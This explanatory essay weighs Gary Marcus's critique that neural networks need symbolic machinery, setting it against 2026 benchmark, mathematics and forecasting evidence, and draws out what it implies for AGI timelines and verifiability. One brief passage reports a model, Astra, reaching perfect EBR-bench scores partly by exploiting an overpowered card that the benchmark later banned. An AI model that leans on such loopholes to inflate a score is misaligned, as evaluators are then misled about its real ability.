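# What the symbolic-manipulation critique of deep learning implies for AI timelines and safety strategy

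## What is the symbolic-manipulation critique, and what depends on it?

The symbolic-manipulation critique of deep learning is the argument that neural networks cannot reach reliable general intelligence just by learning from data, because they lack explicit mechanisms for manipulating symbols. Symbol manipulation means applying explicit rules to variables and structured expressions, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. The best-known critic is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, who has made this argument since the late 1990s, often with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Both are capability skeptics, people who argue that current methods will not soon produce AI with human-level generality.

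The dispute began in psychology, largely over how children learn language. It now bears on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the flexibility and reliability of a capable human across most intellectual work, though sources differ on the exact test. If the critics are right, AGI may be further off than its builders expect, and the systems that achieve it may be easier to check. Anyone who counts on the extra time or the easier checking will have neither if the critics are wrong.

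### Learning from examples and applying a rule

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by the connection's weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result. During training, a program feeds the network an input, compares the output with the right answer, and uses an algorithm called back-propagation to adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the network gives roughly the right output for each input. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) points out that the basic idea has stayed the same since the field's origins. Researchers have changed the scale (up to trillions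 of weights), the quantity of data, the training methods and the way the units connect.

Nobody writes a rule into such a network, whereas a programmer who wants a computer to copy numbers writes the rule f(x) = x. Here x is a variable, a placeholder that can stand for any number. Because the rule doesn't depend on examples, the program works even on numbers it has never been given.

Marcus, in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of the book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), uses a tiny case to show how far apart learning and rule-following can be. Suppose the training examples are these:

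| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

When asked what output goes with 1111, people say 1111, but Marcus's multilayer perceptrons (networks in which each layer of units feeds the next) generally gave 1110.

The reason lies in the arithmetic of training. Back-propagation changes each weight by an amount

Δw = η · δ · x

where x is the activity of the unit that the connection leaves, δ is the error signal at the unit where it arrives, and η is a small constant that sets the size of the step. In all four examples the last digit is 0. So x is 0 for every connection that leaves the last input unit, Δw is 0 too, and those weights never move. Meanwhile the last output unit has a target of 0 every time, and its connections settle on producing 0 regardless of the input. The other three output units do learn to copy, but their success doesn't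 carry over, because the weights into each output unit change according to that unit's own error. The output units share the layer beneath them, and Marcus argues that this sharing is not enough to transfer the rule.

Marcus stresses that the answer 1110 is a sound induction from the data, which contain no case of a final 1, although people make a different induction. Marcus (2018) reports in *Deep Learning* that networks trained to copy even numbers gave f(15) = 14, and that adding units and layers made no difference. On this account, networks interpolate well among their examples and extrapolate badly beyond them.

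However, Marcus pointed out in 2001 that a network copies every number correctly if a single input unit represents the whole number as its level of activity and connects to a single output unit with a weight of 1.0. He wrote that the blanket statement that such networks cannot represent rules is simply not correct. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) likewise ties success or failure on this kind of rule to how the inputs are encoded and to the training procedure. The copying experiment therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion about one family of networks with one style of encoding and training. Extending that conclusion to deep learning in general took much more argument.

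### How the critique developed

*The Algebraic Mind* was about human minds. Marcus, in *Cognitive Architecture*, its opening chapter, divides symbol manipulation into three hypotheses that can stand or fall separately:

- The mind represents abstract relations between variables.
- It builds structures inside structures, and so can distinguish the book on the table from the table on the book.
- It keeps individuals (Felix) apart from kinds (cats).

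Part of the evidence came from an experiment in which Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of invented "sentences" with an ABA pattern, such as *ga na ga* and *li ti li*. They then played sentences made entirely of new syllables, and the infants attended longer to those that broke the pattern, such as *wo fe fe*. Memory for particular sounds can't explain that difference. Marcus said in the book that he had not proved that the mind manipulates symbols, and he did not argue that every form of neural network must fail.

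By 2018, the critique was aimed at deep learning as an engineering method. Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, its opacity, its weak grasp of cause and effect, and how easily it can be fooled. He cited an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted irrelevant sentences into passages that sixteen reading systems had to answer questions about. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus concluded that deep learning would have to be combined with other techniques to reach AGI, and that the field should keep it as one tool among many.

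Marcus and Davis's *Rebooting AI* (2019) presented the case to general readers. McLaughlin's short notice of the book, also titled *Rebooting AI* (2019), reports its view that superintelligent machines were still far away and that AI would need concepts such as time, space and causality. The book's remedy was a large body of knowledge about the world, "represented symbolically" in the words of InfoQ's *Book Review*. The book also connected the technical argument to trust, which is the critique's first link to safety.

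The most demanding version came a year later, in Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). Marcus deliberately set a goal below AGI, "robust" AI that applies what it knows as systematically and reliably as an ordinary adult. He argued that even this requires symbol manipulation, the only known machinery that handles abstract knowledge reliably. In his view, it also requires a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, methods for reasoning over it, and internal models of the world that the system updates as events unfold. His running example of failure was GPT-2, an early LLM. Given six frogs on a log, of which two leave while three join, it put the number remaining at seventeen. It correctly answered with a number, but it had no mechanism for keeping track of the frogs. Marcus wrote that expecting such tracking to emerge from ever larger training sets was "like waiting for a miracle".

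These texts are dated, and newer systems have long since replaced the ones in their examples. Belle and Marcus (2026) give the current position in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with symbolic components such as programs, logic engines or proof checkers. Belle and Marcus argue that purely neural models have limits that are "perhaps fundamentally irreparable", including the lack of any guarantee that an output will respect a given constraint. They call neurosymbolic AI "likely necessary" for progress but not sufficient, and warn against treating it as a magic bullet for trustworthiness.

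Definitions of "neurosymbolic" vary. Belle and Marcus include AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a symbolic deduction engine. They also include LLMs that run code through an interpreter, though they concede in a footnote that this case is debatable. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, says that an LLM isn't neurosymbolic just because it takes symbols as input and output, but that it becomes so once something executes the code it writes. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, are stricter and require symbolic structures with well-defined semantics to take part directly in learning or inference. LLMs often run inside a harness, ordinary software that gives them tools, loops, memory and checks. Many of these arrangements already contain what the critics prescribed if executing code is enough to count as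 neurosymbolic, but much of it is still missing under a strict definition.

### Three claims and a contrary view

Marcus's writings contain at least three claims that are worth pulling apart, because they have different consequences.

The **new-ideas claim** is that general intelligence needs symbolic machinery that nobody yet knows how to build. Marcus comes close to this claim in an interview with Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, where he says that joining networks to classical AI might get us "part of the way there", and that a better idea could come tomorrow or take a decade or more. The history of Cyc helps explain the worry. Doug Lenat started the project in 1984 to write common sense in logic by hand. It took thousands of person-years, and Marcus, who sympathises with its aims, finds the results uncompelling. Cyc can reason over a detailed model of a story, but only after programmers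 have built the model, because it cannot build one from the text. On this view, the missing piece is a way for a machine to learn the structures that existing logic engines need.

The weaker **hybrid claim** is that neural networks must be joined to symbolic components, which may already exist. AlphaGo, which beat a Go grandmaster, combined neural networks with a symbolic search tree. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes a system by Jiayuan Mao in which a network recognises objects and a symbolic algorithm answers questions about how they are arranged. Mao says a neural network alone needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on the task, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many. The article also mentions a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which the vast majority of members said that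 neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence. The poll is evidence of professional opinion, but it doesn't separate members who think the missing components already exist from those who think they have yet to be invented.

The **reliability claim** is that networks without symbolic components will stay too erratic to be trusted. Marcus calls this behaviour "pointillistic", meaning that a system succeeds in many cases and fails in others that look much the same. The claim does not limit what a network can do at its best, so whether it affects AGI timelines depends on how AGI is defined. Erratic behaviour delays AGI if the definition requires it to be as dependable as a capable human. If breadth of ability is enough, AGI could arrive on the expected schedule and still be untrustworthy.

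The three claims are compatible, and Marcus more or less holds all of them. But evidence for one is often not evidence for another. For example, a silly mistake by an LLM supports the reliability claim but is very little evidence about whether fixing the problem requires a new idea or only a tool such as a calculator.

The opposing view is that networks learn whatever symbolic ability they need. Griffiths and colleagues make the best recent case for it in a 2025 paper, arguing that modern networks now show the marks of symbol processing to a degree comparable with people. Brenden Lake is a co-author, even though Marcus's 2018 paper relied on Lake's experiments with Marco Baroni, which had found networks "still not systematic after all these years". About 67% of sentences generated by GPT-2 had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data, and the novel text was generally grammatical.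 Meta-learning, which trains a network across many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones, has let even small networks infer and combine rules from a few examples. The transformer, the design behind LLMs, lets information at one position in a text direct attention to another position, much as a program looks something up in memory.

Griffiths and colleagues also list problems that remain. Misspellings or odd capitalisation can still cause an LLM to give an unsafe answer. LLMs learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million. The networks also acquired their abilities from data, including language and code, that symbolic systems had generated. The paper is mainly about the human mind and makes no forecast of AGI. The computer scientist Richard Sutton takes a bolder position, holding that methods which exploit more computation keep beating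 methods which build in human knowledge. He told Nature that adding a manually crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake".

Both camps could be right, in a way. Marcus wrote in 2020 that if the parts of a successful network turned out to map onto variables, bindings and operations, symbol manipulation would share the credit. That is reasonable as cognitive science, but for planning, it matters whether engineers have to build in this machinery or networks learn it in training. A network that learned its own variables would vindicate much of *The Algebraic Mind* but would not postpone AGI.

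### What each possibility implies

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI, or another stated level of AI, arrives. For example, it might include a one-in-four chance by 2035 and an even chance by 2045. Arguing for longer timelines means moving probability towards later dates, not necessarily ruling out early ones.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system satisfies a precisely stated requirement, called the specification. For the copying task, the specification could be that the output is x for every input string x. With four digits, one can test all sixteen inputs, but only a proof can cover strings of any length. The critics hope that an explicit rule will make such a proof easier to construct. d'Avila Garcez argues that reasoning from rules extracted from a network is "correct by design" for any number of objects, although the rules may match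 the network only approximately. A less ambitious tool is the symbolic guardrail, a rule in ordinary code that blocks an AI system's action if it breaks the rule.

The table sets out what each possibility would imply if it were true. The rows overlap, since the claims do.

| If this is true | Timelines | Verifiability | Main source of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-ideas claim | Longer, and hard to bound | Unknown until someone has the design | Flawed systems in use now; a sudden advance later |
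| Hybrid claim | Little delay if the parts exist | Better for the symbolic parts than for the networks | Capable hybrids that arrive while people expect a delay |
| Reliability claim | Later for work that demands dependability | Poor without outside checks | Erratic failures in systems that people trust |
| Networks suffice | Shorter | Poor, since the rules lie buried in the weights | Very capable systems that nobody can check |

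## How far has the critique been borne out?

Marcus has usually argued from examples of things that neural networks get wrong, and newer models get most of the old examples right. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking a five-year-old questions that Marcus had put to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. She scored 73% and GPT-3 scored 63%. Alexander argued that the child had the same brain parts as an adult but ran the same processes less well, and that perhaps this was true of GPT-3 too. Later models did much better on this kind of task. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the improvement to reasoning models, which are LLMs with a lot of extra training that can double-check their work.

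The lost examples count against Marcus's doubts about scale. They don't show which of the three claims is true, because nearly everything changed between GPT-3 and the systems of 2026, including model size, training and the harness. Marcus now gives much of the credit to the harness.

### Who gets the credit for hybrid systems?

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Its LLM, Claude, reads a request and proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The harness carries out the action and returns the result to Claude, and this repeats until the job is finished.

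Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, calls Claude Code a "massive vindication" of the hybrid claim. His evidence is a 3,167-line kernel in its leaked source code, called print.ts, which has 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested IF-THEN conditions. On his reading, Anthropic turned to classical symbolic AI because a pure LLM is too erratic when a pattern has to be exactly right. He also counts code interpreters, which run programs that an LLM writes, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as support for the hybrid claim.

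The branch count is weak evidence that the system relies on classical AI, because any large piece of ordinary software is full of IF-THEN conditions, including web browsers, which aren't considered classical AI. The count also doesn't show what the branches do. If they plan the task or draw inferences, then symbolic AI shares the thinking. If they mostly parse Claude's output, check permissions and pass messages along, then the thinking happens in the network and the symbolic code only supports it.

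Defenders of neural networks also reply more broadly that connectionism, the view that intelligence can arise from networks of simple units, never implied that a network mustn't use tools, any more than a theory of the brain implies that people mustn't use calculators. Adding the tools also took little work. A few thousand lines of branching code is a small concession compared with Cyc, the decades-long attempt to write down common sense by hand, which Scientific American puts at more than 25 million axioms. One commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in a discussion reproduced by the site frontpage, accepts that coding agents are neurosymbolic and thinks this should have changed Marcus's mind about them. The commenter argues that the LLM is what makes the combination work, because without it only an expert system remains, and expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, never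 did anything comparable.

Code interpreters are a harder case for the defenders. When an LLM writes a short program to count the letters in a word and then runs it, the interpreter applies a rule to a variable, exactly and for any input. Marcus's small networks failed to learn this operation in the copying experiment. Each side can fairly claim partial support from this example, because the interpreter executes the rule but the network writes it, which people once had to do.

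Marcus has better evidence in a robotics experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University, which he describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of pieces one at a time without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. The researchers compared networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements with a hybrid that used a network for perception and a symbolic planner for the moves. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best network 34%. With four blocks, which the systems had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the networks never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

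The right symbolic component can help a great deal when the problem has a known structure and someone has built that structure into the system. Marcus acknowledges that the Tufts system is purpose-built and says he would prefer a general system that works out what each task requires.

Richard Sutton objected to hand-built knowledge in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Chess is one of his examples, although Scientific American points out that Stockfish, now the strongest chess program, combines a neural network with a symbolic search tree. Sutton's objection applies fully to a planner that engineers wrote for one puzzle, but much less to code that a model writes for itself, since no human crafts the symbols in advance. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thinks the whole quarrel is a distraction: "I'm a magpie. I'll do anything that makes my robots better."

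The hybrid claim still describes how people build the best systems, and Marcus deserves credit for holding it when prominent researchers disparaged it. Nobody has shown that general intelligence requires hybrids. Even if it does, many of the components were already available, so the requirement would lengthen timelines very little.

### The mathematics of 2026

AI systems solved several open mathematical problems in 2026, most of which De Toffoli and Duede describe in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under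 a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, count full or partial solutions to 372 open problems across seventeen branches of mathematics. On November 20 Alpöge announced that he had found, with Claude's help, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Four days later OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. Andreas Maier (2026) describes that result in *Matrix Multiplication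 Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

Much of this work relied on Lean, a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, illustrates this with the theorem that no fraction squared equals 2. Whoever writes the proof must supply the idea of writing the supposed fraction as a over b in lowest terms and looking for a contradiction. Lean then checks each line. In Friedman's example, it marks in red the line stating that a and b have no common factor, because the justification given doesn't prove it.

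The networks propose definitions, intermediate results and steps, many of which may be wrong. Lean, the checker, can't identify which steps would be interesting, but it rejects every invalid one. Because checking is mechanical and takes little compute, a system can make many failed attempts for each success.

Developers can use the checker at several points, and the choice matters for the critique. Lean might only certify a finished proof, return errors during the search so that the network can repair its attempt, or help train the network by rewarding valid proofs. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither which of these it did nor how often its system failed. He wrote that the new system could be a step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean with no generality at all.

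That was a fair complaint, although people rather than programs did some of the checking. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the Erdős result. Outside researchers have also re-proved the faster matrix multiplication method, which OpenAI first published in October. Lean may still have been used in training those models, but we can accept that the models found something new without trusting Lean.

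Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it reveals little about AGI. Alpöge guided the work over months. He and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formalised mathematics built by hundreds of people or more. Nothing like it exists for medicine or business. The proof runs to 250,000 pages and had yielded no general lessons. Marcus compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that didn't lead to much else.

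The point about human guidance holds for the Riemann hypothesis but not for all the other results. Proofs and Prompts notes that OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours on each of the October results, so months of collaboration are unlikely. The comparison to Deep Blue is poor because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is also the model inside Claude Code. Marcus's best point is that a machine can check its own work in mathematics but in few other fields.

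Other critics care more about understanding than about AGI. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof should give people insight. DeMillo and Lipton say a theorem earns belief only after mathematicians have read, criticised and absorbed it, and they call the October release "industrial pollution". Friedman believes claims verified in Lean but regards that belief as an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself. These are serious worries about what mathematics is for, but they have little bearing on networks' evident ability to produce long chains of valid reasoning.

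The new-ideas claim has held up less well than the hybrid claim. In 2023 Marcus and Doug Lenat asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence about touching a blue object on a certain date into Cyc's logical language. Scientific American reports that the output represented the date as doing the touching. Cyc could not translate ordinary language into formal structure by itself either. By 2026, networks were writing formal proofs of new theorems, for a proof checker that was more than a decade old.

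### Learning an unfamiliar game

Marcus still thinks important pieces are missing. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, an onstage interview at a 2026 software event, he lists better world models, reasoning about time and space, and the ability to induce structured representations from raw data. He expects these to take at least a decade. This is the current form of the new-ideas claim, and researchers have started to test parts of it.

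ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and then plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% and, in one configuration, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra kept notes in a compact algebraic shorthand that it invented for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of moves. When testers gave it a place to run code, it wrote a maze solver, then added rules for combat and a model of moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw.

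That looks a lot like inducing a structured representation from raw observation. Jiayuan Mao, who builds hybrid systems, told Scientific American in 2025 that she hoped for systems that "invent their own symbolic representation". Astra now does a modest version of this without an engineer supplying the symbols. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, and notes that the games, unlike the real world, are deterministic and closed-ended.

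Models have done less well at learning over longer periods. The research group Epoch AI tests this with EBR-bench, in which a model plays the obscure board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly and may take notes between attempts. The benchmark has 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) found that scores stayed flat over 30 playthroughs. Much of the trouble was tactical. The player's deck of cards serves as health, time and resources, and "fatigue" removes cards from it. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way, and a player choosing moves at random loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, and neither improved. The models also kept to a few kinds of deck, though they had good reason to experiment.

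This result was soon out of date. On Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the best models now score above the median human on average. Astra at first got there partly by exploiting one overpowered card, which helped it reach a perfect score on over half its attempts, as Epoch AI reported in October. Epoch has since banned the card, though its best human player had used it too. Practice has also started to help. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives when given ten playthroughs instead of two, and other leading models gained two or three.

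A weakness remains here, but it is smaller than in July. The models carry lessons forward only through written notes and automatic summaries. Auditors hired by Epoch found that the models of that time left contradictions in their notes and cluttered them with irrelevant anecdotes. Going from 10 playthroughs to 18 made little difference. The benchmark also covers only the first five days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25.

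These two benchmarks also allow a rough check on Marcus's statement that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling, since they include results for the same model with different harnesses. At its highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that carried forward only its written notes, and 98.6% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The harness made a large difference, but the better one added memory for the network's own reasoning and no new rules of inference. On EBR-bench, Epoch AI informally tried Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, in place of its simple harness and saw no significant gain. New models brought a significant gain within months.

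The new-ideas claim is still defensible, but it is much weaker than it was, because there is now a mechanism by which a network could form explicit rules about an unfamiliar world. Its defenders can still point to open-ended problems, where nobody supplies a score and the rules change, and to learning that continues for months.

### Systems that still can't be trusted

The reliability claim has fared best. Models still invent facts, and their performance can be erratic. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra with the plainer harness scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with a little reasoning. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best score in July was 56%, after models had worked for up to weeks at a time.

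But this evidence supports only the first part of the claim, that current systems are too erratic to trust without outside checks. That part is hard to deny. The evidence doesn't support the second part, that symbolic components would fix them. In his post on the Tufts experiment, Marcus says that Claude Code "still makes plenty of mistakes, and still can't be trusted". If Claude Code is neurosymbolic, as he insists, then adding symbolic components to a neural network isn't enough to make it reliable.

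Marcus accepts this and calls the hybrid approach a starting point. But he can't then credit Claude Code's successes to its symbolic parts and blame its failures on the LLM without some way of telling which part did what. Lean provides one in mathematics by accepting or rejecting each proof. Most of what a coding agent does has no equivalent check, and the second half of the reliability claim remains unproven.

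### Scoring the predictions

Marcus's forecasts offer another test of the critique. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor collects many people's forecasts and grades those that have come due. Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage (described below), and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor marks this correct, judging that AI could perhaps pass the task on reading novels but not any four.

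Marcus did better than most of the others on the list. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor marks false in the relevant sense. Elon Musk had expected AI to be probably smarter than any single human, which Taylor marks mostly false. Taylor also warns of a selection effect, since people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot.

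Still, a forecast about one calendar year is a narrow test. In the same list, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI solved one the following September. Someone who planned around Marcus's correct forecast for 2025 would have had about nine months after the year ended before AI did something many people thought was decades away.

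Dave Goldblatt, who writes a newsletter, tried to score all of Gary Marcus's claims about AI. His *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* covers 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Goldblatt had AI models extract 2,218 testable claims and score them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Claude and ChatGPT worked through the posts separately, and their verdicts were then reconciled.

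The headline is that Marcus was right more often than wrong where the evidence was checkable, and most accurate when he was specific and technical. The breakdown by type is more useful:

- Of 120 claims about hallucination, meaning an AI model's tendency to make things up, the models scored 57% as supported.
- Of 63 claims about a financial bubble, they scored 41% as contradicted.
- Claims that deep learning was "hitting a wall" did worst of the technical ones. In the discussion on frontpage, Goldblatt says that Marcus made them more often even as contradictions piled up.

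The method is shaky, as Goldblatt admits. The main scores come from Claude's own judgement, with no record of the reasoning or sources behind each one. ChatGPT did a more conservative cross-check, which grouped the claims into 164 themes and relied on AI companies' own documentation. In the same discussion, one critic found that many of the "supported" claims were vague, obvious or matters of opinion, such as the claim that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Goldblatt agreed that without a trail of evidence, the dataset is more of a first draft than a final assessment.

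Even a careful version would count every claim equally, whether it is a correct remark about a cat's paw or a wrong forecast about the future of deep learning. Only the forecast matters for AGI timelines, or for any argument that infers low risk from limited capability. The scores are also nine months old, so they predate the mathematics results, which further weaken the "wall" claims, and this autumn's fall in AI shares, which makes the bubble claims look better. But a bubble would be little evidence about whether AI needs symbol manipulation, since investors can overpay for a technology that works.

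### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The bet is a cleaner test because both sides agreed on the terms in advance. Marcus and Brundage published it on December 30, 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

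If p is the probability that AI manages eight tasks, Brundage's side of the bet breaks even when

2,000p = 20,000(1 − p)

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. Brundage therefore needed to be very confident to offer these odds, while Marcus needed only to think there was more than a 9% chance that AI would fall short. The two warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Each has also pledged to donate his stake even if he wins, to a charity of his own choosing, so the money matters less than the public record.

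A panel of judges, whom both men must accept, will have broad discretion to decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, say a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has done it. Some tailoring to each task is fine, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The evidence on each task as of December 2026 is as follows.

1. *Follow an unseen film*, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions. Game and mathematics benchmarks are little help here, and the humour will be hard to judge.
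2. *Read a new novel* and answer questions about character and motive that go beyond the literal text. This is the task that Taylor thought AI could perhaps already do in 2025, and models have improved since.
3. *Write brief biographies and obituaries* of New York Times length and quality without obvious hallucinations. Invented facts are the main obstacle, but the budget leaves plenty of room for a system that looks up every statement.
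4. *Learn almost any new video game* within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence. On the card game *Slay the Spire* and its sequel, Epoch AI reports that leading models win over 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Fast action games are a different matter.
5. *Write persuasive legal briefs* without inventing cases. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey praises the model for catching unsupported assumptions. A customer's testimonial on a vendor's page is thin evidence, though ordinary software can check whether a cited case exists.
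6. *Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code* for a non-expert, without gluing together existing libraries. The 56% on MirrorCode falls well short, but it dates from July. "Bug-free" is a standard that few human teams meet.
7. *Write Pulitzer-calibre books*, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement. No benchmark can settle this, and the judges will have to rely on taste.
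8. *Write Oscar-calibre screenplays*, again with little or no human involvement. The same difficulty applies.
9. *Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries* with little or no human involvement. The Riemann proof is great enough but had too much human guidance. Navier–Stokes has a better claim to autonomy, subject to the dispute over credit. The judges would also have to decide whether a solution to an old problem shifts a paradigm, and whether mathematics counts as science here.
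10. *Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can verify.* After a mathematician raised concerns, the two men softened this to papers that build on existing formal libraries, with success meaning 20 out of 20. The year's formal proofs suggest that this is within reach, but their makers chose those problems, and a perfect score on someone else's selection is harder.

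The judges have not ruled on any of these tasks. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of them, so Marcus could easily win because AI fell short on books and screenplays and left one bug in its code, even after a year in which networks did much that he had doubted. A win for Brundage would count heavily against the new-ideas claim, but it would not affect the hybrid claim, because the terms allow a system to use any symbolic tools.

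## If the critique is right, how much later does AGI arrive, and what should the time be used for?

The delay depends on which stage of development the critics have found an obstacle in. Someone has to find any idea that is still missing. Developers then have to make it work at scale, which means turning a demonstration on small problems into a system that copes with most intellectual work. After that they have to deploy it, which means making it cheap and dependable enough for real jobs. As a rough sum,

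T = T(idea) + T(scale) + T(deployment)

where T is the number of years from now until AGI is in use. The stages can overlap, so the true wait may be shorter than the sum. A definition of AGI that requires only ability, and not use, removes most of the last term.

The new-ideas claim lengthens T(idea). The hybrid claim may add almost nothing, because the components it calls for may already exist and companies already combine them. Marcus came close to saying this in a 2026 post on X, where he wrote that if the field had done everything he suggested in 2020, "we might actually have reached AGI by now". He added that in the previous three years the field had gone a long way towards the first of his four goals, neurosymbolic AI. This is weak evidence, because it is easy to overrate a plan that nobody followed. But if six years of work might have been enough, the remaining obstacles should not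 take a century to overcome. In the Antithesis interview, he gave a more cautious estimate of at least a decade for the missing pieces, which is still of the same order.

### How long might a missing idea take?

Scott Alexander takes up this question in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that LLMs can't become AGI, and denies that AGI must therefore be far away. His estimate uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If t years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the usual formula for the probability that the next one comes within x years is

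P = x / (t + x)

Setting P to one half gives x = t, and setting it to one quarter gives x = t/3. Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning began, which gives the first two rows below. The third row counts from the start of the Cyc project, which a skeptic might prefer.

| Start of the clock | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance by the end of 2032 |
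|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 40% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 27% |
| Cyc, 1984 | 14 years | 42 years | 126 years | 12.5% |

The result depends mostly on the starting date, which the rule doesn't specify. Alexander asks how often the field produces a breakthrough of a certain size. Someone who dates the search from Cyc asks how long one particular problem has gone unsolved, which is closer to what Marcus has in mind. Even the last row gives a one-in-eight chance that the idea arrives by 2032. The distribution also has such a long tail that its average is infinite, so it is fair to conclude both that the idea could come soon and that it could take a very long time.

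Alexander regards his figures as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems will increasingly help them. But Marcus told Hoffmann in 2025 that venture capitalists wanted to invest only in LLMs, leaving "no oxygen" for anything else. If the missing idea lies outside LLMs, a larger field won't shorten the wait much when nearly everyone in it works on them.

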